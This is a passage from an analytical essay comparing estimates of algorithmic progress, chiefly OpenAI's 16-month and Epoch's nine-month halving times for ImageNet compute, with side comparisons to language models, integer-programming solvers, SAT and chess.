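They also developed a separate 300-epoch recipe for the transformer. The ResNet won by 79.9% to 79.6% when both networks used its recipe, and the transformer won by 80.4% to 79.2% when both used the transformer's. Even when both networks are trained the same way, the winner depends on which one the recipe was developed for. If each network gets its own best recipe, the transformer leads by half a percentage point.

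In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with far more compute. They trained NFNets, convolutional networks from 2021, on JFT-4B, a Google collection of about 4 billion labelled images, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They tried compute budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and performance improved steadily over the whole range.

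| Network | Type | Core-hours of pre-training (TPU-v4) | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that pre-trained transformers beat pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair test. However, they took the transformers' scores from other papers instead of retraining them, and estimated the training times from the speed of the original code. Core-hours also depend on how well a network suits the chip, and they had optimised NFNets for TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, their network would have needed about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", presumably a slip), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g and 230,000 for SoViT, which reverses the order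 but still leaves only a small gap.

The tie is between two modern families, each trained with a modern recipe. It suggests that the move to transformers by itself added little to algorithmic efficiency in image classification. Design may still have mattered, since both families include ideas that AlexNet lacked.

More recent evidence on this is only indirect. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well networks recognise objects from scattered fragments of their outlines. Among models trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment did not match training budgets. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) offers a better method for the next such test. It compares two ways of training on captioned images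 by fitting a curve of error against compute to each. If their ranking changes with compute, the curves cross. Using a constant learning rate greatly reduced the compute needed to measure these curves, because one long run can then supply results for many shorter budgets.

### Why the ImageNet record is hard to extend

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that ImageNet accuracy has plateaued in recent years. Their model is an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple classifier on those numbers, leaving the encoder unchanged, and it scored 88.4% on ImageNet. The best encoders in their comparison that learned from captions scored 89.1% and 89.3%, and a 22-billion-parameter transformer from 2023 scored 89.5% under slightly different test conditions.

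Wrong labels and photographs that show several things account for part of the remaining error. Wightman and colleagues' 600-epoch ResNet-50 scores 80.4% with the original validation labels and 85.7% with ReaL, a later set of labels for the same images, so more than a quarter of its apparent mistakes disappear. With the ReaL labels, DINOv3 and the two caption-trained encoders are practically level, at 90.4% to 90.5%.

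At this level of accuracy, small errors in accuracy lead to large errors in estimates of compute. In the table above, ViT-G used 2.3 times as much compute as ViT-g and gained a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate, a tenth of a point corresponds to about 40% more compute. A tenth of a point is also roughly the standard deviation that Wightman and colleagues found between otherwise identical runs of ResNet-50. If large pre-trained models vary as much, random variation between runs could add or remove several months of apparent progress.

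Image recognition can still improve a lot after ImageNet scores plateau. DINOv3 beat the previous version, from 2023, by only 1.1 points on the ImageNet validation images, but by 12.6 points on ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs, where accuracy rose from 66.4% to 79.0%.

The other obstacle is that leading image models no longer learn from ImageNet's 1.28 million images alone. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and selected 1.7 billion of them for the main part of their training set. The encoder learned from them without labels. A tenth of the training batches still came from ImageNet.

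Lack of information about compute is less of a problem. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, and its main training phase ran for a million steps with 3.7 million tokens (small patches of images) in each. A transformer's forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so both passes together take six:

6 × 6.7 billion × 3.7 million × 1 million ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is around 300,000 times AlexNet's training compute. The estimate leaves out a later phase of training and the second copy of the network that guides the first, so the true total is higher. Siméoni and colleagues also report that one run used 61,440 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports 5,763 chip-hours on the older A100 for an encoder called CAPI. At 30–50% of the A100's peak speed, that is 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

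Unusually, these papers report the computing used for the whole project as well as for the final model. The CAPI project used 3.75 million A100-hours, about 650 times as much as the final run. The DINOv3 project used around nine million hours, nearly 150 times as much as one run. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper on the previous version, gives 22,000 hours for one training run and about 200,000 chip-days for the project, which is more than 200 times as much. Each project produced several models, so failed runs and experiments account for only part of the difference. Still, a measure that counts only the final run leaves out nearly all of the computing that went into these encoders.

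A researcher could add DINOv3 to a statistical model like Epoch's with a reasonable figure for compute, but the figure for data would be much harder to interpret. Siméoni and colleagues used DINOv2 to sort the Instagram pictures, so an earlier model's training helped choose the data for the later one. They also trained their smaller encoders to imitate the large one. Counting only a small encoder's own FLOP would make it look very efficient, even though it depends on a training run that used far more compute.

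Continuing OpenAI's simpler series would take little compute, since a modern network needs only a few epochs to match AlexNet. But recent papers on image encoders don't report the compute used to reach AlexNet's level, because the encoders' designers are aiming at much harder targets.

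## Why the company and academic figures differ

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimated nine months. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a 16-month halving time gives a saving of about 40-fold and a nine-month one about 650-fold, a difference of a factor of 17. Erdil and Besiroglu call their estimate "consistent with, yet slightly shorter than" the earlier one, which understates the difference. They suggest that OpenAI chose too easy an accuracy target and that old networks benefit from newer software when retrained, but neither suggestion explains much of the gap.

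### How much the overlap means

The two estimates don't formally conflict, because Epoch's 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months includes the other estimate of 16 months. *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* calls them consistent for this reason in a footnote. But the interval is wide enough to include almost any figure a forecaster might have guessed beforehand.

Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, restates the rate for image recognition as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval that starts at 0.244. That lower limit corresponds to a halving about every 15 months, so OpenAI's figure of 16 months falls just outside the interval. If the interval leaves a 10% chance on each side, Epoch's analysis implies slightly less than a one in ten chance that progress was as slow as OpenAI's figure.

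The ends of the 95% interval are rough. Erdil and Besiroglu used 100 bootstrap samples to estimate the error ranges of their coefficients. If they used the same number for the halving time, the slow end of the interval depends on the two or three slowest samples.

### Did OpenAI choose too easy a target?

Erdil and Besiroglu used their own statistical model to calculate the halving time at five levels of accuracy, to show that an easy target makes progress look slower. The last column converts each halving time into a saving over seven years.

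| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) | Saving over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 1,900-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 2,500-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 5,900-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 53,000-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 5 × 10^37-fold |

AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is 63.3%, which puts it near the top of the table. (The paper gives 36.7%, but that is the error rate.) If OpenAI's figure were slower because its target was easy, the model should give a halving time of about 16 months in the first row, but it gives less than eight. Raising the target from 60% to 80% shortens the halving time by only one month, while the gap to be explained is seven months.

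OpenAI's own result for the harder target, matching ResNet-50's accuracy, was 17 months, or about 14 if a likely error is corrected. Both figures are much closer to 16 months than to nine.

The table is a weaker test of the explanation than it looks. In Epoch's model, a year of better algorithms is worth the same multiple of compute at every level of accuracy, so the model can't capture old designs reaching their limits at high accuracy. The halving time varies with the target only because the model also has a small yearly term for better use of data. That term's coefficient is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so it may well be zero. If it is zero, every target within reach has the same halving time, about 8.1 months.

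The 88% row reflects a quirk of the equation. With the published coefficients, the data curve limits a network trained only on ImageNet's standard images to less than 88% until about 2023, so the compute needed to reach 88% is infinite before then. Just afterwards it is finite and falls extremely fast, so the halving time can be arbitrarily short, depending on the dates chosen. The 84% row is also affected, since the same coefficients give a halving time of about four months in 2012 and about six in 2021. Without the 88% row, the longest halving time in the table is only 1.4 times the shortest.

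### The same target makes the gap wider

At AlexNet's accuracy, the published halving times for training compute are 7.7 months from Epoch and 16 months from Hernandez and Brown. Epoch's model implies that a 2019 network could match AlexNet with about 1,900 times less compute, while Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold reduction.

A 1,900-fold saving in computation is hard to believe. ShuffleNet uses 0.14 billion operations per image, the fewest of any network in OpenAI's comparison, while AlexNet uses 0.77 billion. AlexNet's training also took 90 passes through the images. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy in a single pass would have cut computation about 500-fold for ShuffleNet and about 180-fold for EfficientNet-b0. To save 1,900-fold, either network would have to skip most of the images or use much smaller ones. Even the 650-fold saving implied by the nine-month headline figure is more than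 ShuffleNet could achieve with one full pass.

The 60% row describes a modern network trained with very little compute, which is probably outside the range where the model is reliable. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the model produces predictions even for a network with too little compute to process all its images, and that these predictions are meaningless.

It is fairer to compare the company and academic figures at ResNet-50's accuracy, because many published networks are near it. Interpolating from the table gives a halving time of about seven months at that accuracy, or roughly a 60-fold reduction in compute over the three and a half years between the ResNet paper and EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown report a tenfold reduction, and OpenAI's list of records implies a 23-fold reduction, which is still less than half of the 60-fold figure.

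### Faster libraries don't change a count of operations

The second explanation concerns software such as cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast routines for neural networks. OpenAI compared operation counts, which a faster library doesn't change. The library would matter if OpenAI had compared training times, because a retrained AlexNet benefits from the faster routines too.

The compute totals for AlexNet confirm that newer software doesn't explain the difference between the 44-fold and 650-fold figures. If it did, OpenAI's copy would have needed about a fifteenth of the original's compute. By the stricter count, the copy used 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP, slightly more than the 4.7 × 10^17 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the original. The two runs ended at slightly different accuracies, so the comparison isn't exact, but it rules out anything close to a factor of 15. The copy also had better starting values,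 but any benefit from those wouldn't be due to faster libraries.

Software could still distort Epoch's own compute figures where they rely on chip time and an assumed utilisation rate. If better libraries kept later chips busier, the resulting gain would be counted as algorithmic progress.

How much this matters depends on how many of the 124 entries rely on chip time, which the paper doesn't report. Its main text describes estimates based on architecture, dataset size and epochs, which means counting operations, while an appendix describes both methods. Some entries may well have lacked an operation count. Epoch extended a collection by Thompson and colleagues, and VentureBeat's *MIT researchers warn that deep learning is approaching computational limits* reports that Thompson's team analyzed operations per pass and hardware used separately, reflecting the two kinds of information available.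 Erdil and Besiroglu put their dataset on GitHub, so anyone who can identify the method behind each entry could count the ones that rely on chip time.

At most, this could make a true halving time of 16 months look like about 13. That assumes every entry relied on chip time and actual utilisation rose from 30% to 75% over seven years, the whole range that Epoch's guide reports for convolutional networks on single chips. To make the halving time look like nine months, utilisation would have to rise 17-fold, for example from 5% of peak speed to 85%. The real effect is probably much smaller than three months, because at least some of the entries must come from counting operations.

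### The record and the average

OpenAI's trend follows the network with the lowest compute at each date, while Epoch's equation describes typical published networks. The best and typical networks improve at different rates only if the ratio between their efficiencies changes over time. If the best network is always four times as efficient as the typical one, both have the same halving time.

In the appendix to OpenAI's study, Hernandez and Brown list the compute that each of the 16 networks needed to match AlexNet. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those figures against year of publication gives a halving time of about 14 months. Using all the networks instead of the six record holders therefore closes only about two months of the seven-month gap.

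The fit also gives an error range, which OpenAI's study lacks. The standard 95% interval runs from about 10 to 23 months, and it is probably too narrow because the networks aren't independent (three are ResNets of different sizes from one paper). Epoch's figure of nine months is just outside the interval. Both rates are therefore uncertain enough that chance could explain a good part of the difference between them.

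These 16 networks are not a random sample of published networks, since every one from 2017 or later is either a small design for phones or EfficientNet-b0.

### Small networks and large ones

Small networks dominate the later part of OpenAI's trend because they need little compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Without the phone networks and EfficientNet, the trend would have ended with GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold reduction in compute in 2014, because none of the larger networks from 2015 and 2016 beat it. A 4.3-fold reduction over the four years to 2016 means that the compute needed halved about every 23 months. Including the small networks made OpenAI's rate faster, so it can't explain why that rate is slower than Epoch's.

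Epoch's Erdil and Besiroglu kept at most three "top models" per paper. If "top" means most accurate, this rule tends to drop the smallest versions of a design, which are the most likely to reach AlexNet's accuracy with record-low compute.

Keeping only the top three may also make the effect of compute harder to measure, because it discards some of the clearest evidence. That evidence comes from papers that test one design at several sizes, where the year and method are the same and only the size differs. Without it, the estimate relies more on comparisons between papers, where later models also tend to use more compute.

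The effects of compute and time are hard to separate. Coefficients of 0.21 for compute and 0.11 for each year are within the reported intervals and give a halving time of 16 months. For a series of networks whose compute grew 2.4-fold a year, these coefficients and Epoch's central values predict exactly the same rise in the compute term. The two pairs can be told apart only by using networks that depart from such a trend, and those departures include the random errors that tend to make the effect of compute look too small.

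### Architecture search

EfficientNet-b0, the last point in OpenAI's trend, came partly from an automated search over designs. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks designed this way because they expected extra compute to improve these networks differently from other models.

The end date of OpenAI's trend does not explain why the two studies disagree. OpenAI's halving time is almost the same if the trend ends with ShuffleNet v2 in June 2018. If nobody had improved on that network by May 2019, the halving time would have lengthened to 18 months, which widens the gap.

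Adding searched networks to Epoch's data would probably widen the gap too. EfficientNet came late and was unusually accurate for its compute, and networks like that raise the yearly term and shorten the halving time. Leaving them out means Epoch doesn't have to decide whether to count the compute spent on the search, but it also removes progress that had little to do with searching. EfficientNet's designers introduced a rule for enlarging a network's depth, width and image size together, and Hernandez and Brown cite results in which this rule was at least five times as efficient as cruder methods.

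### Did progress speed up after 2019?

OpenAI's trend stops in May 2019, whereas Epoch's dataset includes the large transformers of the early 2020s. Both estimates could be right for their own period if progress accelerated after 2019, but the acceleration would have to be drastic. Halving every nine months on average over the ten years to 2022 gives about 13 halvings. At OpenAI's rate, only five had happened by 2019, which leaves eight for the last three years, or one every four and a half months.

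The 2020 paper by Thompson and colleagues, published before the large transformers, implies a halving time of 10.8 months. This also suggests that the difference from OpenAI's figure comes more from the method or the data than from the years covered.

### Re-analyses that would settle it

Erdil and Besiroglu proposed the two explanations in the Epoch paper, but neither study tested them. The single-pass limit, the line through all 16 networks, the utilisation calculations and the alternative coefficients are new arithmetic on the published figures. The judgements about which way each choice of networks pushes the result are also new. Together they make it unlikely that an easy target or faster libraries account for the gap, but they can't show how much of the remainder is chance and how much comes from errors in Epoch's compute figures.

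Some of the checks need no new training. Erdil and Besiroglu published their code, so another researcher could remove the entries based on chip time and fit the equation again. If the halving time stayed near nine months, software would no longer be a plausible explanation. The same person could put the searched networks back, or include every size of each design, and measure how much the compute coefficient changes. Applying OpenAI's method to Epoch's dataset would be just as useful. This would mean finding the lowest compute that reached accuracies such as 70%, 76% and 80% in each year. If that minimum halved about every 15 months, the statistical model would be the likely source of the faster figure. If it halved every nine months, OpenAI's small set of networks would be the more likely reason the figures differ.

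To test properly whether the target matters, researchers would have to run new experiments that train designs from several years with the same range of compute. These would include an enlarged AlexNet with far more compute than it had in 2012 and a modern network with far less than its designers intended. The runs would be small by current standards, since one with 1,000 times AlexNet's compute would use about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The resulting curves would show directly how much compute each design needs to reach each accuracy, without assuming that a year of progress has the same effect at every scale.

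## The same measurement in translation, games and classical computing problems

Hernandez and Brown also compared systems for translation, Go and the video game Dota 2, and found halving times of six months or less, far shorter than the 16 months they found for image recognition. But each of these shorter times comes from comparing only two systems. Longer records from older fields of computing mostly show slower progress than in image recognition.

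### Pairs of systems in translation and games

As with AlexNet, they counted the later system's compute only until it matched the earlier one. In English-to-French translation, the earlier systems were Seq2Seq (2014) and GNMT (2016), two early neural networks for translation, and the later one was the Transformer (2017), which researchers later adapted for images. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its program OpenAI Five from scratch and called the new run "Rerun".

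| Level to match | Older system's compute (FLOP) | Newer system's compute at that level | Saving | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 4.0 × 10^19 | 20% of 3.3 × 10^18 | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | 1.4 × 10^20 | 68% of 2.3 × 10^19 | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.4 times AlphaZero's full run | 56% of AlphaZero's full run | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
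| OpenAI Five | not given | not given | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The percentages show how much of its training the newer system had completed when it matched the older system's performance. AlphaZero, for example, did so after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so the saving is 4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000, or about 8.

The 61-fold saving in translation is the best supported of the four. At the image-recognition rate, the saving over three years would have been a little under fivefold. The compute figure for Seq2Seq comes from OpenAI's survey of large training runs and the Transformer's from the paper that introduced it, so the two may not be exactly comparable. But their ratio would have to be off by a factor of 13 to bring the halving time up to image recognition's 16 months.

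Even so, a rate calculated from two systems depends heavily on which two. In OpenAI's image-recognition series, ShuffleNet v1 needed 1.9 times less compute than MobileNet v1, which came out eleven weeks earlier, so the compute needed halved about every three months. MobileNet v1 needed 2.6 times less than GoogLeNet, which came out 31 months before it, a halving every 23 months. Either pair alone would have given a badly wrong rate. Both translation comparisons end with the Transformer, an unusually large advance. If nobody had improved on it for the next two years, the halving time over the whole five years would have been ten months instead of six.

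The Go and Dota figures have another weakness, because in each case one laboratory improved on its own system. The first version of an ambitious system is often wasteful, since its builders are still finding out what works. OpenAI trained the original OpenAI Five for ten months and repeatedly altered the network, while updates changed the game about every two weeks. The Rerun used the final network and the final version of the game. Much of the fivefold saving in compute may come from not repeating this trial and error, and a laboratory can make that saving only once. If the measured rate of one halving every 25 days continued for a year, training would need about 25,000 times less compute.

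Hernandez and Brown accept that rates from a single group over such short periods are not directly comparable with the long-run rate for image recognition. They add that Go would need only another threefold gain over the following five years to beat the image-recognition rate over the whole period. That is correct, but they had no data on whether that gain would happen.

### Reinforcement learning

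Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compiled a longer record for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Dorner used learning curves from published papers and counted samples instead of FLOP. A sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of a video game. A method that reaches the same score with half as many samples has twice the sample efficiency.

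On a standard set of 57 Atari games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older program's score served as the target. On simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk, it doubled every 5 to 24 months for programs given the exact state of the simulation, and every 4 to 9 months for programs that learned from images.

Two of these three ranges include OpenAI's 16 months, but using fewer samples doesn't necessarily mean using less compute. Many of the improvements work by learning more from each sample, which takes extra computation. Researchers cut the number of samples needed by one Atari program, Rainbow, more than tenfold, largely by adjusting its settings so that it updated its network more often. One version used 32 times as much compute per sample. If that version needed a tenth as many samples, its total compute roughly tripled, which would be a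 loss of efficiency by OpenAI's measure.

The trends are also short. If the walking trend had continued, a program would have learned to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner thinks is most likely impossible. On the full set of Atari games, the 2018 record for sample efficiency still stood when Dorner wrote. Record scores had kept rising, partly because the largest projects were using 450 times as many frames per game as in 2015. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also describes record-setting programs as typically ignoring learning efficiency. Nobody seems to have extended Dorner's doubling times since.

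### Integer programming: 13 months or 42?

Operations research has much longer records of algorithmic progress. Linear programming means finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, for example when deciding how much to ship from each warehouse. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. Companies sell software called solvers for both kinds of problem, and researchers can run old and new versions on the same machine.

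Bixby, in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, tested successive versions of two solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, on almost 1,900 real mixed-integer problems. Hernandez and Brown plotted his results by date and found a 500,000-fold speed-up over about 20 years, or a doubling every 13 months. Moore's law would have given a speed-up of about 1,500-fold over the same period. They warn that Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. They also say they know of no related field with greater measured progress over that period.

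Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found a much slower rate of progress. They compared the best solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020 on one modern computer. Better algorithms made linear programs about nine times faster to solve and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster. Solver speed therefore doubled about every six years for linear programs and every 42 months for mixed-integer ones.

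In a test of hardware's contribution, the same software, an old version, ran about 20 times as fast on a new computer as on an old one. Twenty years of Moore's law would give a speed-up of about 1,000-fold. So algorithms for mixed-integer programs improved faster than the hardware did in practice, but much more slowly than Moore's law.

The two studies cover different periods and combine their results differently. Hernandez and Brown describe Bixby's measure as the total time spent on all the problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds for each. A 500,000-fold fall in that total would mean that the newest solver averaged no more than 0.06 seconds per problem. Yet the 2007 version of CPLEX failed to finish a third of a very similar collection within the same limit. The 500,000 almost certainly comes from multiplying the gains between successive versions, which can combine gains made on different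 problems.

According to Koch and colleagues, Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of 68-fold, or a doubling every 32 months. A doubling every 13 months would have given a speed-up of about 28,000-fold. Lodi's figure is probably too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit, and nobody knows how long it would have needed for the rest.

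Koch and colleagues faced the same problem. Their 50-fold figure covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. In the 2017 edition of the standard collection, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems, while the new ones solved them in an average of 104 seconds. The table shows how the speed-up changes when researchers assign a time to those failures. The doubling times are calculated from the reported speed-ups.

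| Time assigned when an old solver fails | Speed-up over 20 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (problem left out) | 50-fold | 42 months |
| One hour, the time limit | 37-fold | 46 months |
| 24 hours, the time limit | 335-fold | 29 months |
| Ten times a 24-hour limit | 1,647-fold | 22 months |
| 100 times a 24-hour limit | 8,125-fold | 18 months |

Koch and colleagues consider the largest of these numbers inflated and prefer to report the 50-fold speed-up and the newly solvable problems separately. AlexNet's gain in accuracy is hard to assess for the same reason.

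### Logic problems and chess

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) reviewed records from logic problems, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

The logic problem is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which involves determining whether some combination of true and false values makes a formula true. Grace compared results on problems reused in a public competition between 2007 and 2011. On problems that came from industry or were made by hand, the best solving time on similar hardware fell by 19% a year, halving about every 39 months.

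She found much faster progress in a list that a SAT researcher had compiled to illustrate the field's success. One problem on it took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement, though some of that may be due to hardware. Every solver tested up to 2008 failed on another problem from the list. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

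Chess programs gained around 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Grace thinks hardware may account for about half of that, though the evidence is noisy. Chess enthusiasts estimate that doubling the processor speed adds about 60 points. If both estimates are right, better programs added about 25 points a year, as much as doubling the processor speed every 29 months would. There were some long pauses, and nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in a single jump in 2008.

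### Which problems have a record at all

Hernandez and Brown expect similar rates elsewhere only in tasks with heavy investment and widely agreed progress. They are less confident that the rate is similar across image recognition, language and games. They also suggest there may be an algorithmic equivalent of Moore's law for "optimization problems of interest", and cite the records from chess, Go, SAT and operations research in support.

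The condition about agreed progress makes the hypothesis nearly circular, because a task on which methods had barely improved would be excluded and could never count as evidence against it. A forecaster also can't apply the condition to a new task until much of the progress has already happened.

Measurable tasks are a biased sample for other reasons too. Grace points out that people tend to report on problems that are improving quickly, and that having a clear score helps direct effort towards whatever it measures. She trusts competitions more than surveys made afterwards, and the two sets of SAT results show why. Dorner chose popular tasks because they had enough published results, and warns that popularity is probably correlated with sustained progress. Robotics also had benchmarks, but few people used them. Only 31 papers had cited one benchmark from 2018, and only one of those included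 a result on it, which isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives an example of how such a sample can mislead. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors "in many areas", but its evidence came only from linear solvers.

Sherry and Thompson compiled a broader list of 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and traced improvements through more than 1,137 research papers. Each family consists of methods for one exactly defined problem, such as sorting. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone had found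 a way to avoid an exponential number of steps.

The rate also depends on the size of the problem.

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

At a million items, the median family took about five years to double in speed. These are scale-dependent gains.

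These results don't imply that half of all AI tasks will see no progress. Some of the families that did not improve had already reached a proven mathematical limit, and nobody has shown that image recognition is near one. Sherry and Thompson also excluded approximate methods, which include neural networks. On the other hand, textbooks cover important problems, and many of even those did not improve rapidly.

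The evidence supports a weak version of OpenAI's hypothesis. The computation needed to solve problems that many people work on often falls exponentially for a decade or more, at a pace not far from that of hardware improvement. But the evidence doesn't support a common halving time of about 16 months. Mixed-integer programming meets both of OpenAI's conditions, and its speed doubled only every 42 months on the problems that old solvers could handle. Translation improved much faster, but the evidence is two comparisons with the same new design. Language models have a longer record, and the computation they need to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, according to a 2024 abstract quoted in *revisiting algorithmic progress*. These cases give a forecaster little reason to choose 16 months over five years for a task with no record of its own, such as most of robotics.

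## Language models: a similar rate, and gains that depend on scale

Language modelling offers the best test of whether the image-recognition rate holds elsewhere in AI, because researchers have published comparable results on it since 2012. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, close to the nine months Erdil and Besiroglu found for images. Later experiments suggest, however, that developers get most of this gain only when they train with a lot of compute.

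### Carrying the image method over to text

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how bad the predictions are, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models on three standard text collections. They needed each model's loss on unseen text, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, and had all four for 231 models. As in the image study, they kept at most three models from any paper, which removed about 50 more.

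They started from a scaling law that other researchers had fitted to transformers:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. To add algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year, so that a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In halving times (T), this means

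1 / T(compute) = 1 / T(parameters) + 1 / T(data)

If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data every 12, for example, the compute would halve every eight.

The 8.4-month estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, and pooling the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the study's authors, uses updated data and gives a still wider interval of a 1.5-fold to 64-fold fall in compute per year, or a halving time of two to 20 months.

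The agreement with image recognition is weaker evidence than it looks. Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both studies, and the two teams used similar methods. Both fitted an equation with a steady yearly gain to published results and assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. Both also had to separate the effect of the year from the effect of compute, which rose together. An error in any of these steps would probably distort both estimates in similar ways. The intervals are also so wide that almost any plausible result for text would have overlapped with the one for images.

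The two rates also measure somewhat different things. More than half of the networks in the image study were trained on the same 1.28 million images. Developers of language models choose their own training text, and Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text. They attribute most of the algorithmic gain to better use of data, whereas in the image study better use of compute mattered far more. But Epoch AI warns in its review that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result for text.

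At the estimated rate, better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Ho and colleagues are cautious about this number. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a model with enough compute to reveal one.

### Do better laboratories use more compute or less?

Some laboratories have better methods than others, and the quality of a laboratory's methods may affect how much data and compute it chooses to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can bias the estimate in either direction.

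Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the equation has no term for the quality of a laboratory's methods, so it attributes the whole advantage to data. This overstates the effect of extra data, which makes a year of progress appear equivalent to less extra data than it really was, and the estimated rate is too low. If instead a laboratory with excellent methods can lead the market with a modest dataset, while a weaker rival compensates with a huge one, the equation understates the effect of data and the estimated rate is too high.

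Whitfill finds both scenarios plausible. He simulated them using the real publication dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The usual procedure estimated 16.5% a year when better methods tended to go with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to go with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). He warns that these figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

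Other researchers have cited the note as a reason to think the estimate is about ten times too high. The factor of ten comes from comparing two values of β, the exponent for data. It was about 0.37 in experiments that varied only the scale of training, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Ho and colleagues divide the yearly coefficient by β to get the rate of progress for data, so using 0.37 would make that rate about nine times slower. If the same correction applied to compute as a whole, the halving time would be more than six years.

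Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there is good reason to doubt it. The experimenters' equation includes E, the loss that no model can remove, but Ho and colleagues' preferred equation leaves it out. Without a separate term for E, adding data removes a smaller fraction of the modeled loss, so β comes out lower. The yearly coefficient shrinks for the same reason, so the ratio of the two may hardly change. Ho and colleagues also tested equations with E and report that the halving times stayed about the same. Whitfill's objection makes the estimate much less certain, but it doesn't show that the true rate is nine times slower.

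According to Whitfill, the same problem affects almost every estimate based on published results. That includes Epoch's nine-month estimate for image recognition. OpenAI's 16-month estimate is much less exposed to it, because Hernandez and Brown retrained the networks themselves.

### Adding up the known improvements

If algorithms really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to identify the ideas responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

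| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent, an older rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67-fold |
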